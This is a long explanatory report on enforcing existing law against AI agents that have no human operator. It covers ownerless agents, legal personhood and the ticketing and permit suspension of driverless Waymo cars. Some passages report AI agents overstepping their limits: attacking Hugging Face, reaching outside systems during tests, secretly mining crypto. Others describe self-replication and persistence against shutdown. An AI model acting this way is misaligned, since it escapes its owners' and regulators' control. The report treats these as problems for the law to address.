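# How existing law can be enforced against AI agents that have no human operator

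## What does it mean for an AI agent to have no human operator?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions to achieve a goal without a person approving each step. Some agents drive cars; others write and run code, trade, or buy services online. They pose a practical problem for legal systems because ordinary enforcement tools, from traffic tickets to court orders, depend on a person whom the authorities can find, notify and compel to obey. How serious the problem is depends on who, if anyone, is responsible for the agent, and two cases fall near opposite ends of the range.

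Suppose a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel runs a red light. A ticket usually goes to the operator, the person who controls a system at the moment it acts, but this car has none. It does have a company that sent it onto the road and collects the fares, and a police officer can probably identify that company from the name on the door.

Suppose a program earns enough money online to pay its own server bills. Its owner dies, the program keeps running, and years later it does something harmful. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses this hypothetical to argue that a search for the responsible person can fail. The agent has no operator, and it may also have no responsible party, meaning a human being or legal entity that the law can hold answerable for what it did. Someone may still legally own the program, because a dead owner's property passes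 to heirs or, where there are none, usually to the state. But a lawsuit against an heir who has never heard of the program and doesn't have its passwords is unlikely to achieve much.

### Who stands behind the agent

Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, sorts deployments into three kinds in a 2026 article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. In the first, one firm both builds the agent and deploys it, or puts it to work, as when a robotaxi company runs its own fleet. In the second, the developer and the deployer are different but both known. Peter Steinberger created the digital assistant OpenClaw, for example, and according to Tech Policy Press, millions of people have begun using it, each giving it access to their own services and data. In the third, nobody can identify a developer or a deployer. These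 are ownerless agents, meaning that their developer, deployer or owner no longer exists or cannot be identified.

An operator can be missing in all three arrangements. Nobody is operating an OpenClaw assistant that answers messages while its user sleeps, just as nobody is driving the robotaxi. Only the ownerless agent also lacks a responsible party. Rajagopalan tests five bodies of doctrine against the three arrangements: agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. Each fails for the ownerless agent, though at different points, because nobody is there to bear the responsibility. Rajagopalan proposes a six-layer scheme, beginning with registration, that would make a human responsible again.

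In an essay introduced by Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson call an agent "untethered" when there is no meaningful or actionable way to trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. This can happen in several ways. The agent's creator may release it on purpose, die, or vanish. An agent may start other agents, which start others in turn, until nobody can trace the last one to whoever launched the first. Someone may fine-tune a model or merge it with another person's, so that even a known original developer is not clearly the author of the result. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, add two ways for agents that run on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The owner may lose the cryptographic keys that control the agent, or the owner may be an online collective whose members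 gradually leave.

Cowen and Pearson also include agents whose formal owner is an empty shell company and agents whose maker is in a country like North Korea. A court could name an owner in both cases, but enforcement runs into trouble at different stages. With the North Korean developer, this happens when the court tries to assert power over someone it cannot reach, and with the shell company it happens only at the very end, when there is no money to collect.

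### The steps of enforcement

The law has several tools for dealing with a broken rule. A citation, such as a traffic ticket, is a notice that charges someone with an offence, usually minor, and requires them to pay or come to court. Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the person harmed. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt, with fines or jail. Seizure differs in that officials take control of a thing, such as a car, a server or the contents of an account, often without the owner's cooperation.

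Lawyers make a related distinction between actions in personam and actions in rem. An action in personam is against a person, and a claimant who wins can pursue all of that person's property. A pedestrian who sues a robotaxi company over a broken leg brings this kind of action. An action in rem is against a thing, as when a government asks a court for title to criminal proceeds, whoever owns them. The judgment reaches only that thing or the security that someone has given for it.

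Whichever tool they choose, the authorities or the victim must take roughly six steps. They must detect the breach, attribute it to someone, formally notify that party (known as service of process), establish that a court has power over the party or the thing, obtain an order or sanction, and then collect the money or make the conduct stop. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* gives a similar list of what law needs to function: ways to identify responsible actors, trace causation and attribute authority and, where money or serious risk is involved, funds and a way to resolve disputes. The difficulty of the six steps differs among the three arrangements.

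| Step | One firm builds and runs the agent | Developer and deployer differ, both known | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the breach | Usually possible | Harder if the victim cannot tell that software acted | Equally hard, and no company reports the incident |
| Attribute it | Leads to the firm | Contested: each party can blame the other | Fails |
| Give notice | Works, once the law says where to send the paper | Works for both parties | Fails: no known recipient |
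| Establish the court's power | Works where the firm does business | Works, though the parties may sit in different countries | Fails against a person; may work against a thing within reach |
| Impose an order or sanction | Works if the rule covers the firm and not only a "driver" | Works after the court has sorted out the blame | No one to fine or command |
| Collect, or make the conduct stop | The firm pays or changes the software | One party may lack money, or control over copies that others run | Possible only through assets, machines or service providers |

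For the single firm, no step in this sequence fails outright. The problems are mostly in how laws are drafted. If a traffic code refers only to a driver, an officer has nobody to ticket when a car drives itself, even though everyone knows whose car it is. A legislature can fix that, as Britain did with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the Act relieves the person in the car of criminal liability for the driving while the car drives itself, and makes the manufacturer or software developer answer for offences that result from the way it drives.

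When the developer and the deployer are separate, attribution is the weak step because too many parties could be responsible. One company trains the model, another adapts it, a third builds the software that connects it to the web, and a user writes the instruction. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, requires the victim to show that there was a harm, that a particular party was responsible for it, and that reasonable care would have prevented it. Each defendant has an incentive to blame the others. The agent's own behaviour can make attribution harder still. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that tried to satisfy competing requests, some of them from people other than their owner, with results for which no single human could reasonably claim responsibility. A court can still hear claims against the developer and the deployer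 together and divide the blame, but that takes time and lawyers, and for a small loss the expense may leave the victim with no practical remedy.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues observe in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that the current protocols for identifying agents to one another can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap". It affects agents with solvent owners as well as ownerless ones, though an investigator can usually close it after the fact when there is a solvent owner.

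When an AI agent has no human operator, an investigator cannot trace its actions to a responsible person, and the legal steps that depend on that attribution fail. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that nobody can begin to assess whether a human was negligent before identifying the AI that acted and tying its actions to a human who sent it. Strict liability, which makes a party pay even if it took every reasonable care, still requires a defendant. Courts can open a case against an unnamed person, but that procedure assumes the court can name someone later. The remaining targets are property and intermediaries. A court may be able to proceed in rem against property within its reach, as admiralty courts do against ships, or give orders to the companies that host the agent and move its money.

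### Property and not a person

A victim who has no operator to sue cannot sue the agent instead, because current law does not treat it as a legal person. A legal person is anything, such as a human being or a corporation, that can hold legal rights or duties in its own name. The law treats AI systems as property that people own, license and sell. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor and typically place liability on developers, deployers or operators. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also takes the view that an AI cannot bear responsibility, because it has no legal personhood, intent or capacity.

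Bills before the Argentine Congress and in Delaware would create legal entities for AI agents to run (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). By contrast, Ohio's House Bill 469, quoted by the Institute for Family Studies, would bar any AI system from legal personhood. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can attach consequences to what an AI does without granting it personhood, while keeping humans responsible for it.

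Because an AI agent is legally property, it cannot own money. An agent that "holds" cryptocurrency has technical control of the keys to a wallet, the digital account from which the coins move, but it does not own the coins. They must belong to some person, known or unknown, or to nobody. Either way, a court that wants to take them has to deal with the agent's control of the keys.

### Do ownerless agents exist?

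Agents that act without supervision do exist, and some have caused harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the breach to OpenAI, as Hadfield and colleagues recount. On 16 November California sued, alleging, according to Blycha and colleagues, that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that the tests were simulations without internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March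 2026) reported that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had discovered an agent attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during its training.

No human chose the offending act in any of these incidents, but each can be traced to an organisation with a name and an address. The incidents therefore provide evidence about agents without an operator, but little about cases with no responsible party. Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks may be harder to trace, either because a malicious deployer hides its involvement or because an AI without a human principal runs itself on poorly monitored machines.

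Agents with access to money also exist. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey built on an open-source model and allowed to post on the social network X. In October 2024 its posts prompted the creation of a cryptocurrency token, and some observers later called it the first AI millionaire, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. It had limited autonomy, and its maker is publicly known. Spore.fun, which also launched in 2024, comes closer to having agents without owners. Hu and Fangting describe agents there that have their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and breed successors. The system uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor in which an agent can generate keys that not even its deployer can extract. The same paper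 also describes agents that outlive their owners, but these are part of an openly speculative design exercise that includes a fictional technical standard dated 2035.

A wallet by itself does not free an agent from human control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this point against companies that advertise "autonomous" agents: the wallet removes the need for a human to approve each payment, but whoever runs the servers can still switch them off. Qu and colleagues turn the distinction into a ladder of four levels. At the bottom, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power, and shutting down the process ends the matter. At the next level the agent pays its own way, which requires

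E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends in that period on running the model, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent can outlast its sponsor's interest, yet it still depends on a particular host or account, and the host can stop it whatever its balance. The third level is where the final step of enforcement comes under strain too. The agent now copies itself to new machines, and it persists if new working copies appear faster than anyone takes old ones down. The fourth adds the ability to revise its own code and strategy as conditions change.

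In March 2026, Qu and colleagues judged that the existing crypto agents fell well short of the top. Most relied on a single source of income, typically issuing joke "meme coins", and a change in one platform's policy could ruin them. Benchmarks suggested that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks, but the tests were mostly isolated jobs and did not require an agent to stay in business for months.

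Evidence on copying is more recent and comes from the laboratory. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and the researchers expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their historical rate. Models replicating this way might take days to double in number, but there would be no central point at which to shut them off.

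The parts of the server-bill story therefore exist separately. Some agents earn money, some control their own keys, and some models can copy themselves under test conditions. None of these published cases combines these abilities in an agent that supports itself, resists shutdown and has no findable developer or deployer. Such an agent could still exist without being recognised, because an ownerless agent that did modest harm could easily be mistaken for an ordinary criminal's software. Broughel, discussing Cowen and Pearson's essay, concedes that nobody knows whether fully untethered agents will become common, and repeats their observation that thousands of hobbyists already run open-source bots on their own machines. Most of those bots would presumably stop soon after their owners stopped paying for the electricity or the model subscription, but an agent that could pay those bills itself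 could keep running.

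## How can police cite a car that has no driver?

On 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light and pulled it over. The car was a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and had no one in the driver's seat. The officers could not write a ticket because, as the department put it in a social media post, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (quoted in Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*, 2025). They had to contact Waymo instead, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*.

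The officers couldn't ticket the car, even though its ownership was clear, because California law required them to issue tickets for moving violations to a driver or operator. Moving violations are offences in how someone drives, such as speeding or running a red light, and they counted against that person's driving licence. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained that a citation had to go to a licensed person, which a driverless car doesn't have. His explanation appeared in a Los Angeles Times story that the Miami Herald also ran as *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

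Waymo was nevertheless getting thousands of tickets at the time, for parking.

### Tickets that go to the owner

When a parking officer finds a car in a bus stop, the driver has usually gone, so parking law holds the registered owner responsible. The officer notes the number plate, and the city looks up the owner's name and address and sends a demand for payment. It makes no difference whether a human or a computer parked the car. Camera tickets often hold the owner responsible too, because a photograph of a number plate identifies the owner much more reliably than a photograph of a windscreen identifies the driver.

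The lack of a driver does not prevent San Francisco from collecting parking fines. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars got 589 tickets there in 2024, with fines of $65,065, then 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. Fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 came to $957,008. The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was taking up a space reserved for particular vehicles such as tour buses. Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026) reports that one stretch of kerb near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets. In November 2026 someone filmed a Waymo car driving through the city with a ticket still stuck to the windscreen, but the company says it pays through a programme that the city's transport agency runs for fleets.

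It is unclear whether the fines have improved Waymo's parking. They average about $115 a ticket, or roughly $50 per car per month across a Bay Area fleet that grew from about 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Waymo also received tickets about 80% faster in 2026 than in 2025, so tickets seem to have increased at least as quickly as the fleet, although each car may have been making more trips. In Austin, Texas, where Waymo had run up $9,325 in parking fines by July 2026, Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, counted 64 violations for the same mistake. A driver fined for stopping in a tow-away zone will probably remember the sign, but for a fleet to avoid the mistake, someone at the company has to decide that fixing it is worth an engineer's time.

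California could have closed the San Bruno gap by sending moving violations to the registered owner as well. With human motorists, the usual objection is that it seems unfair to mark an owner's licence for the driving of a friend who borrowed the car. That objection mostly doesn't apply to a robotaxi, because Waymo both owns the car and controls the software. But a similar objection would apply if people bought self-driving cars for themselves. A private owner asleep in the back seat has no more influence over a U-turn than a taxi passenger does, so the fine would go to somebody who can't fix the problem. California decided to direct enforcement at the maker of the driving system instead.

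### California's notice of noncompliance

The California legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, after San Francisco public safety officials raised concerns about driverless cars. Philip Ting, the assembly member who wrote the bill, said it would treat these cars as if a real person were at the wheel. The DMV adopted the detailed rules in April 2026, and since 1 July police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer of the autonomous technology, so if a Jaguar fitted with Waymo's technology runs a red light, Waymo receives the notice.

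California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. During a traffic stop, the officer may speak to the remote operator, a company employee who can communicate with people at the scene, and say that a notice of noncompliance is coming. The same rules require companies to answer calls from police and other first responders within 30 seconds. The officer then fills in a form with the alleged violation, the number plate, and the date, time and place. The form must also state that the autonomous technology was engaged, presumably because a human driver could be given an ordinary ticket.

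The officer leaves the notice where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept. Each company has to describe that place in its First Responder Interaction Plan, a manual for police and other emergency services. If a company representative comes to the scene, the officer can hand them the notice. If there is no traffic stop, for instance because the officer saw the violation but couldn't follow the car, the notice goes to an address listed in the plan. The rules thus specify in advance where the notice should go, which is the problem that service of process has to solve in a lawsuit.

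The company must then submit the notice electronically to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The officer can shorten this to 24 hours by marking the notice for priority review, if the car's behaviour reasonably suggested a danger of injury to others. A company could perhaps dispute when it "received" a paper notice left in an empty car, but its argument would be weak if its remote operator had just discussed the notice with the officer. A company that misses the deadline risks having its permit restricted or losing it.

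Once the DMV has the notice, it reviews the incident and can investigate. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the evidence the DMV may request, including video from the start of the stop, the car's speed and acceleration, the braking and steering commands, and the distance to objects in its path. An officer who stops a human driver seldom has such complete evidence. The DMV then decides what the company has to correct, if anything. If the company can't correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* quotes the DMV's term for these measures, "incremental enforcement actions", which can go as far as revocation.

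### A notice without a fine

The notices carry no fine, although headlines like KTVU's called them tickets and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that police could now "cite" companies for moving violations. According to the committee's paper, no penalties are specified, and it is unclear what the DMV will do, if anything, when it receives a notice. By contrast, a human driver who gets a ticket has to pay it, and loses their licence after enough violations.

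The committee also found that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and that it isn't clear how an officer could check that the company passed it on. The DMV therefore relies on companies to report their own violations. The threat to the permit gives them a strong reason to comply, but only if the DMV can find out when a notice is missing. Having officers send the DMV a copy would largely solve this at little cost.

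There seems to be no published count of the notices police have issued since 1 July. The California DMV should be able to produce one, since it listed the notices among the data that manufacturers would have to report under the rules. Without a count, it's hard to know whether officers use the form at all. On 10 November 2026 a news channel shared video of a Waymo speeding past traffic on a San Francisco freeway and apparently trying to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding the traffic back. The highway patrol had not commented when Maxwell wrote about it the next day, so it is unclear whether anyone issued a notice. The DMV has shown that it will act against a permit holder by banning Waymo from state freeways later that month (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

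Defenders of the notice can reply that a fine is the wrong tool for software, because a fine is meant to make a driver more careful next time and has no such effect on the car's computer. Groveman argues for addressing the manufacturer because it is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour. A correction by the manufacturer can reach every car in the fleet, whereas a ticket to a human driver improves one driver at best. On this view, the notice is enough without a payment because the right people learn of the violation and have to respond to it.

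The reply is reasonable about the car, but a company cares about money and chooses which faults its engineers fix first, so a fine could influence that choice. Evidence of whether it does has to come from places where driverless cars already get fines.

### Who counts as the driver elsewhere

Arizona and Texas addressed citations for driverless cars years before California did. Arizona's Executive Order 2018-04 allowed cars on the road without a human driver only if the company testing or operating them acknowledged that it could receive traffic citations. The Arizona legislature enacted a similar scheme in 2021.

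In 2017, Texas added section 545.453 to its Transportation Code, under which the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator for the purpose of judging whether the car obeyed traffic law, even if that owner is far from the car. The section also treated the driving system as licensed to drive. Together, these provisions resolve both difficulties that California's DMV described, so an officer can use the ordinary ticket with the ordinary fine. The phrase "owner of the automated driving system" works well for a robotaxi fleet. It may cause arguments over a privately owned car, whose buyer owns the vehicle but perhaps only has a licence to use the software.

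Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides up the driver's role. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", the company that answers for how it drives. Some vehicles will also have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits within reach of the controls and must take over if the car signals for it. While the car drives itself, this person has immunity for how it drives, but not for other duties, such as keeping it insured. The immunity ends if the car has signalled for a takeover and the time allowed has passed. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

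If a self-driving car runs a red light in Britain, the Act treats the event as a traffic infraction and leaves the response to a regulator, instead of putting the company on trial as though it were the driver. The regulator can order the company to correct the fault, make it offer redress to people affected, impose a financial penalty, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Like California, Britain sends violations to a safety regulator instead of a traffic court, but the British regulator can also impose financial penalties. The scheme is largely untested because, as of June 2025, the government planned to have the whole Act working only in the second half of 2027.

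Germany's 2021 amendments to its Road Traffic Act require every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve a manoeuvre that it proposes when it is stuck. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that somebody does this job. The supervisor is not the driver and does not have to watch constantly. A supervisor who ignores a signal to deactivate the vehicle has broken a personal duty, and the authorities can pursue them for it. But if the vehicle runs a red light without warning, the supervisor has probably done nothing wrong. German law generally allows fines for regulatory offences only where someone acted intentionally or negligently, so there may be nobody to fine for the violation. The authorities would have to act through the vehicle's operating permit instead.

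Of these places, Texas offers the best evidence about fines, thanks to a dispute over school buses.

### The Austin school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and to wait until the bus moves, its driver signals them on, or the lights and stop arm are no longer active. All Austin Independent School District buses have cameras that record violations. Under a 2015 city ordinance, police review the video and issue a $300 citation, according to the trade magazine School Transportation News. The citation goes by mail to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a Waymo robotaxi is Waymo LLC, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Austin police could therefore cite a robotaxi for this offense even though it had no driver.

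Fines seem to deter human drivers in the district. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that only about 1% of ticketed drivers offend again. In the article, the district's transport director says that violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the current camera contractor arrived, and points to a drop in repeat offenders.

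The cameras recorded Waymo cars passing stopped buses illegally 19 times between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November 2025. By March 2026 the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets, and the company had paid every one on time, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. At $300 each, the tickets came to $7,500. "The Waymos were not learning", said Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police. Waymo's tickets were a tiny share of all violations, though 25 in seven months would be very unusual for a human driver. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports more than 6,700 school-bus citations in total since August 2025. Across the country, human drivers pass school buses illegally about 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based estimate in Education Week (2026).

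Waymo found and fixed a fault, which it described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the stop arm was still out.

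Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of the next scheduled update, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars. The formal recall followed on 10 December and required no further work, because Waymo owned every car and had already updated the software.

It's difficult to say how much the tickets had to do with this. Waymo identified the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring, and that case did not lead to a citation. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. It noted that the company's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo decided to send out the fix 13 days after the investigation opened. The company linked 12 citations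 to the fault, so the tickets may have helped its engineers see a pattern, and the district's videos certainly gave the regulator something to ask about. But a few thousand dollars in fines can hardly have mattered much to Waymo compared with a federal investigation.

On 5 November Waymo told the district that software updates were in place, but on 20 November the district's lawyer replied that there had been five more violations since. The latest of the 19 violations then on the district's list was on 14 November, and Waymo was still updating cars until the 17th, so some or all of the five may have involved the old software, which makes them weaker evidence against the fix. The later violations are harder to attribute to the old software. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and according to its transport director two or three more violations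 followed. On 19 December a Waymo drove through the opposing lane as a child got ready to cross the street to a bus. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, and only one more ticket followed by early March. Violations in Austin had therefore become less frequent, though the Christmas holidays account for part of the lull.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo stopped on the morning of 12 January for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to the company's remote assistance service to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles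 also passed the bus during the stop, three of them before the car sent its query. The November update was not designed to prevent a wrong answer from a remote assistant. A rule like Germany's, which places duties on the human who supervises the car, might at least have given the authorities a person to question about the error.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the previous year's update had been adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents could fall after the fix even if violations per car had fallen, because the faulty release was on the road for only about two months before the correction, while the period since includes most of a school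 year, during which Waymo expanded into several new cities. The public can't work out the rate because NHTSA has not disclosed the total. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), although schools were closed for a good part of that time.

The case partly supports both sides of the argument about California's notice. Waymo changed the behaviour of more than 3,000 cars in only 12 days, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could match. But a single release had spread the fault across the fleet almost as quickly, and cars kept passing school buses for reasons the update did not remove. Austin's experience also shows that a company can pay a $300 fine promptly and carry on, so California would gain little by attaching an ordinary traffic fine to its notice. A penalty that rose steeply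 each time the same fault recurred might work better, though we can't tell from Austin's experience how large it would have to be.

The district's main demand, in its letter of 20 November, was that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, and the city could not impose the restriction because Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017.

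## When does suspending permission work where a ticket does not?

The California DMV has powers over driverless cars that Austin lacked. Under the April 2026 rules, it can limit where, when, how fast and in what weather a company's cars run, and how many the company sends out. It can also require a human test driver in each car and, if that isn't enough, suspend or revoke the company's permit. Texas gave its motor vehicles department the power to suspend a company's permission in 2025, through Senate Bill 2807.

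A regulator can use these powers without working out which human was at fault. A prosecutor trying to convict a driver of speeding has to show that this person was driving and that the car was going too fast. The DMV has to determine that the company's operations are dangerous before it restricts a permit, but it doesn't have to establish whether the cause was a coding error, an outdated map or a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The company has to find the cause and show that it has dealt with it if it wants to use public roads.

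The procedure depends on how urgent the danger is. The California DMV must ordinarily give a company 30 days' written notice before suspending its permit, but it can restrict or suspend the permit at once if it determines that the driving poses an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the order is a suspension, the company must show at the hearing why the suspension should not continue. The director or an employee of the DMV presides, so a company may feel that it gets an independent hearing only if it goes on to court.

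American constitutional law has long allowed the government to act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a laboratory found a drug in his horse's urine. Nobody had shown who drugged the horse, but state rules presumed that the trainer had done it or carelessly let it happen. The Supreme Court agreed that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but ruled for the trainer because the state had not guaranteed him a prompt hearing afterwards. California's 21-day limit would largely answer that objection.

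The permit also helps the DMV get evidence without waiting for a notice of noncompliance. The DMV can demand an account of similar incidents based on any credible report, including one on social media, and a company that fails to respond in time risks suspension. The rules also direct police to send the DMV a copy of any notice they issue without a traffic stop, which narrows the reporting gap that the Assembly committee described.

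### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its trouble with construction zones started the following spring in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. An internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

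On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger, said his car "started freaking out" near the merge. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Parks explains in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, while service on ordinary streets continued.

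On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive themselves on freeways. The company began sending out new software on 16 June, and every car had it by 29 June. The update helped the cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Passengers had to wait until 29 July, when the company reopened freeway rides in Phoenix and promised them in other cities "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

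The update did not solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three were probably the cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, although *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates that event to 5 November. The attempt to overtake the highway patrol happened at about the same time.

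The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November, though the public learned of the order only on the 17th. DMV spokesperson Groveman said driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). To get the ban lifted, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Until then, the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

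Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority. It would have been awkward to tell Arizona regulators that software banned as a hazard in California was fine on their roads, and Phoenix had seen incidents of its own. But Waymo may also have been thinking about lawsuits, or may have agreed that the software wasn't ready.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished the software update for this fault on 6 November. The other recall concerned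 closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy for that fault, and at the end of November it was still keeping the cars off freeways.

### Who decides when the problem is fixed

Waymo stopped driving on California's freeways twice in 2026. In the summer it decided for itself when to resume, but in November it needed the DMV's agreement.

A vehicle recall gives a regulator limited control. Under federal law, a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, normally within five working days, and remedy it for free. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, but the manufacturer usually acts first. In June NHTSA (2026) acknowledged Waymo's recall in a letter that asked the company to check the details against its records. The manufacturer designs the remedy, and a recall generally doesn't require anyone to stop using the vehicle while the remedy is being prepared.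 NHTSA can step in again if the remedy fails, as it has with the school-bus recall, but by then the cars have been on the road for months.

In California, the DMV can immediately suspend vehicles because their driving system is under an open federal recall. The closed-lane recall covers Waymo's whole driverless fleet and has no final remedy, so the DMV could apparently take every driverless Waymo in the state off the road, including those on city streets, where this fault doesn't arise. It has not done so. This power could also lead companies to put off calling a fault a defect, since they might lose their permits over the recall.

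### What happened to Cruise

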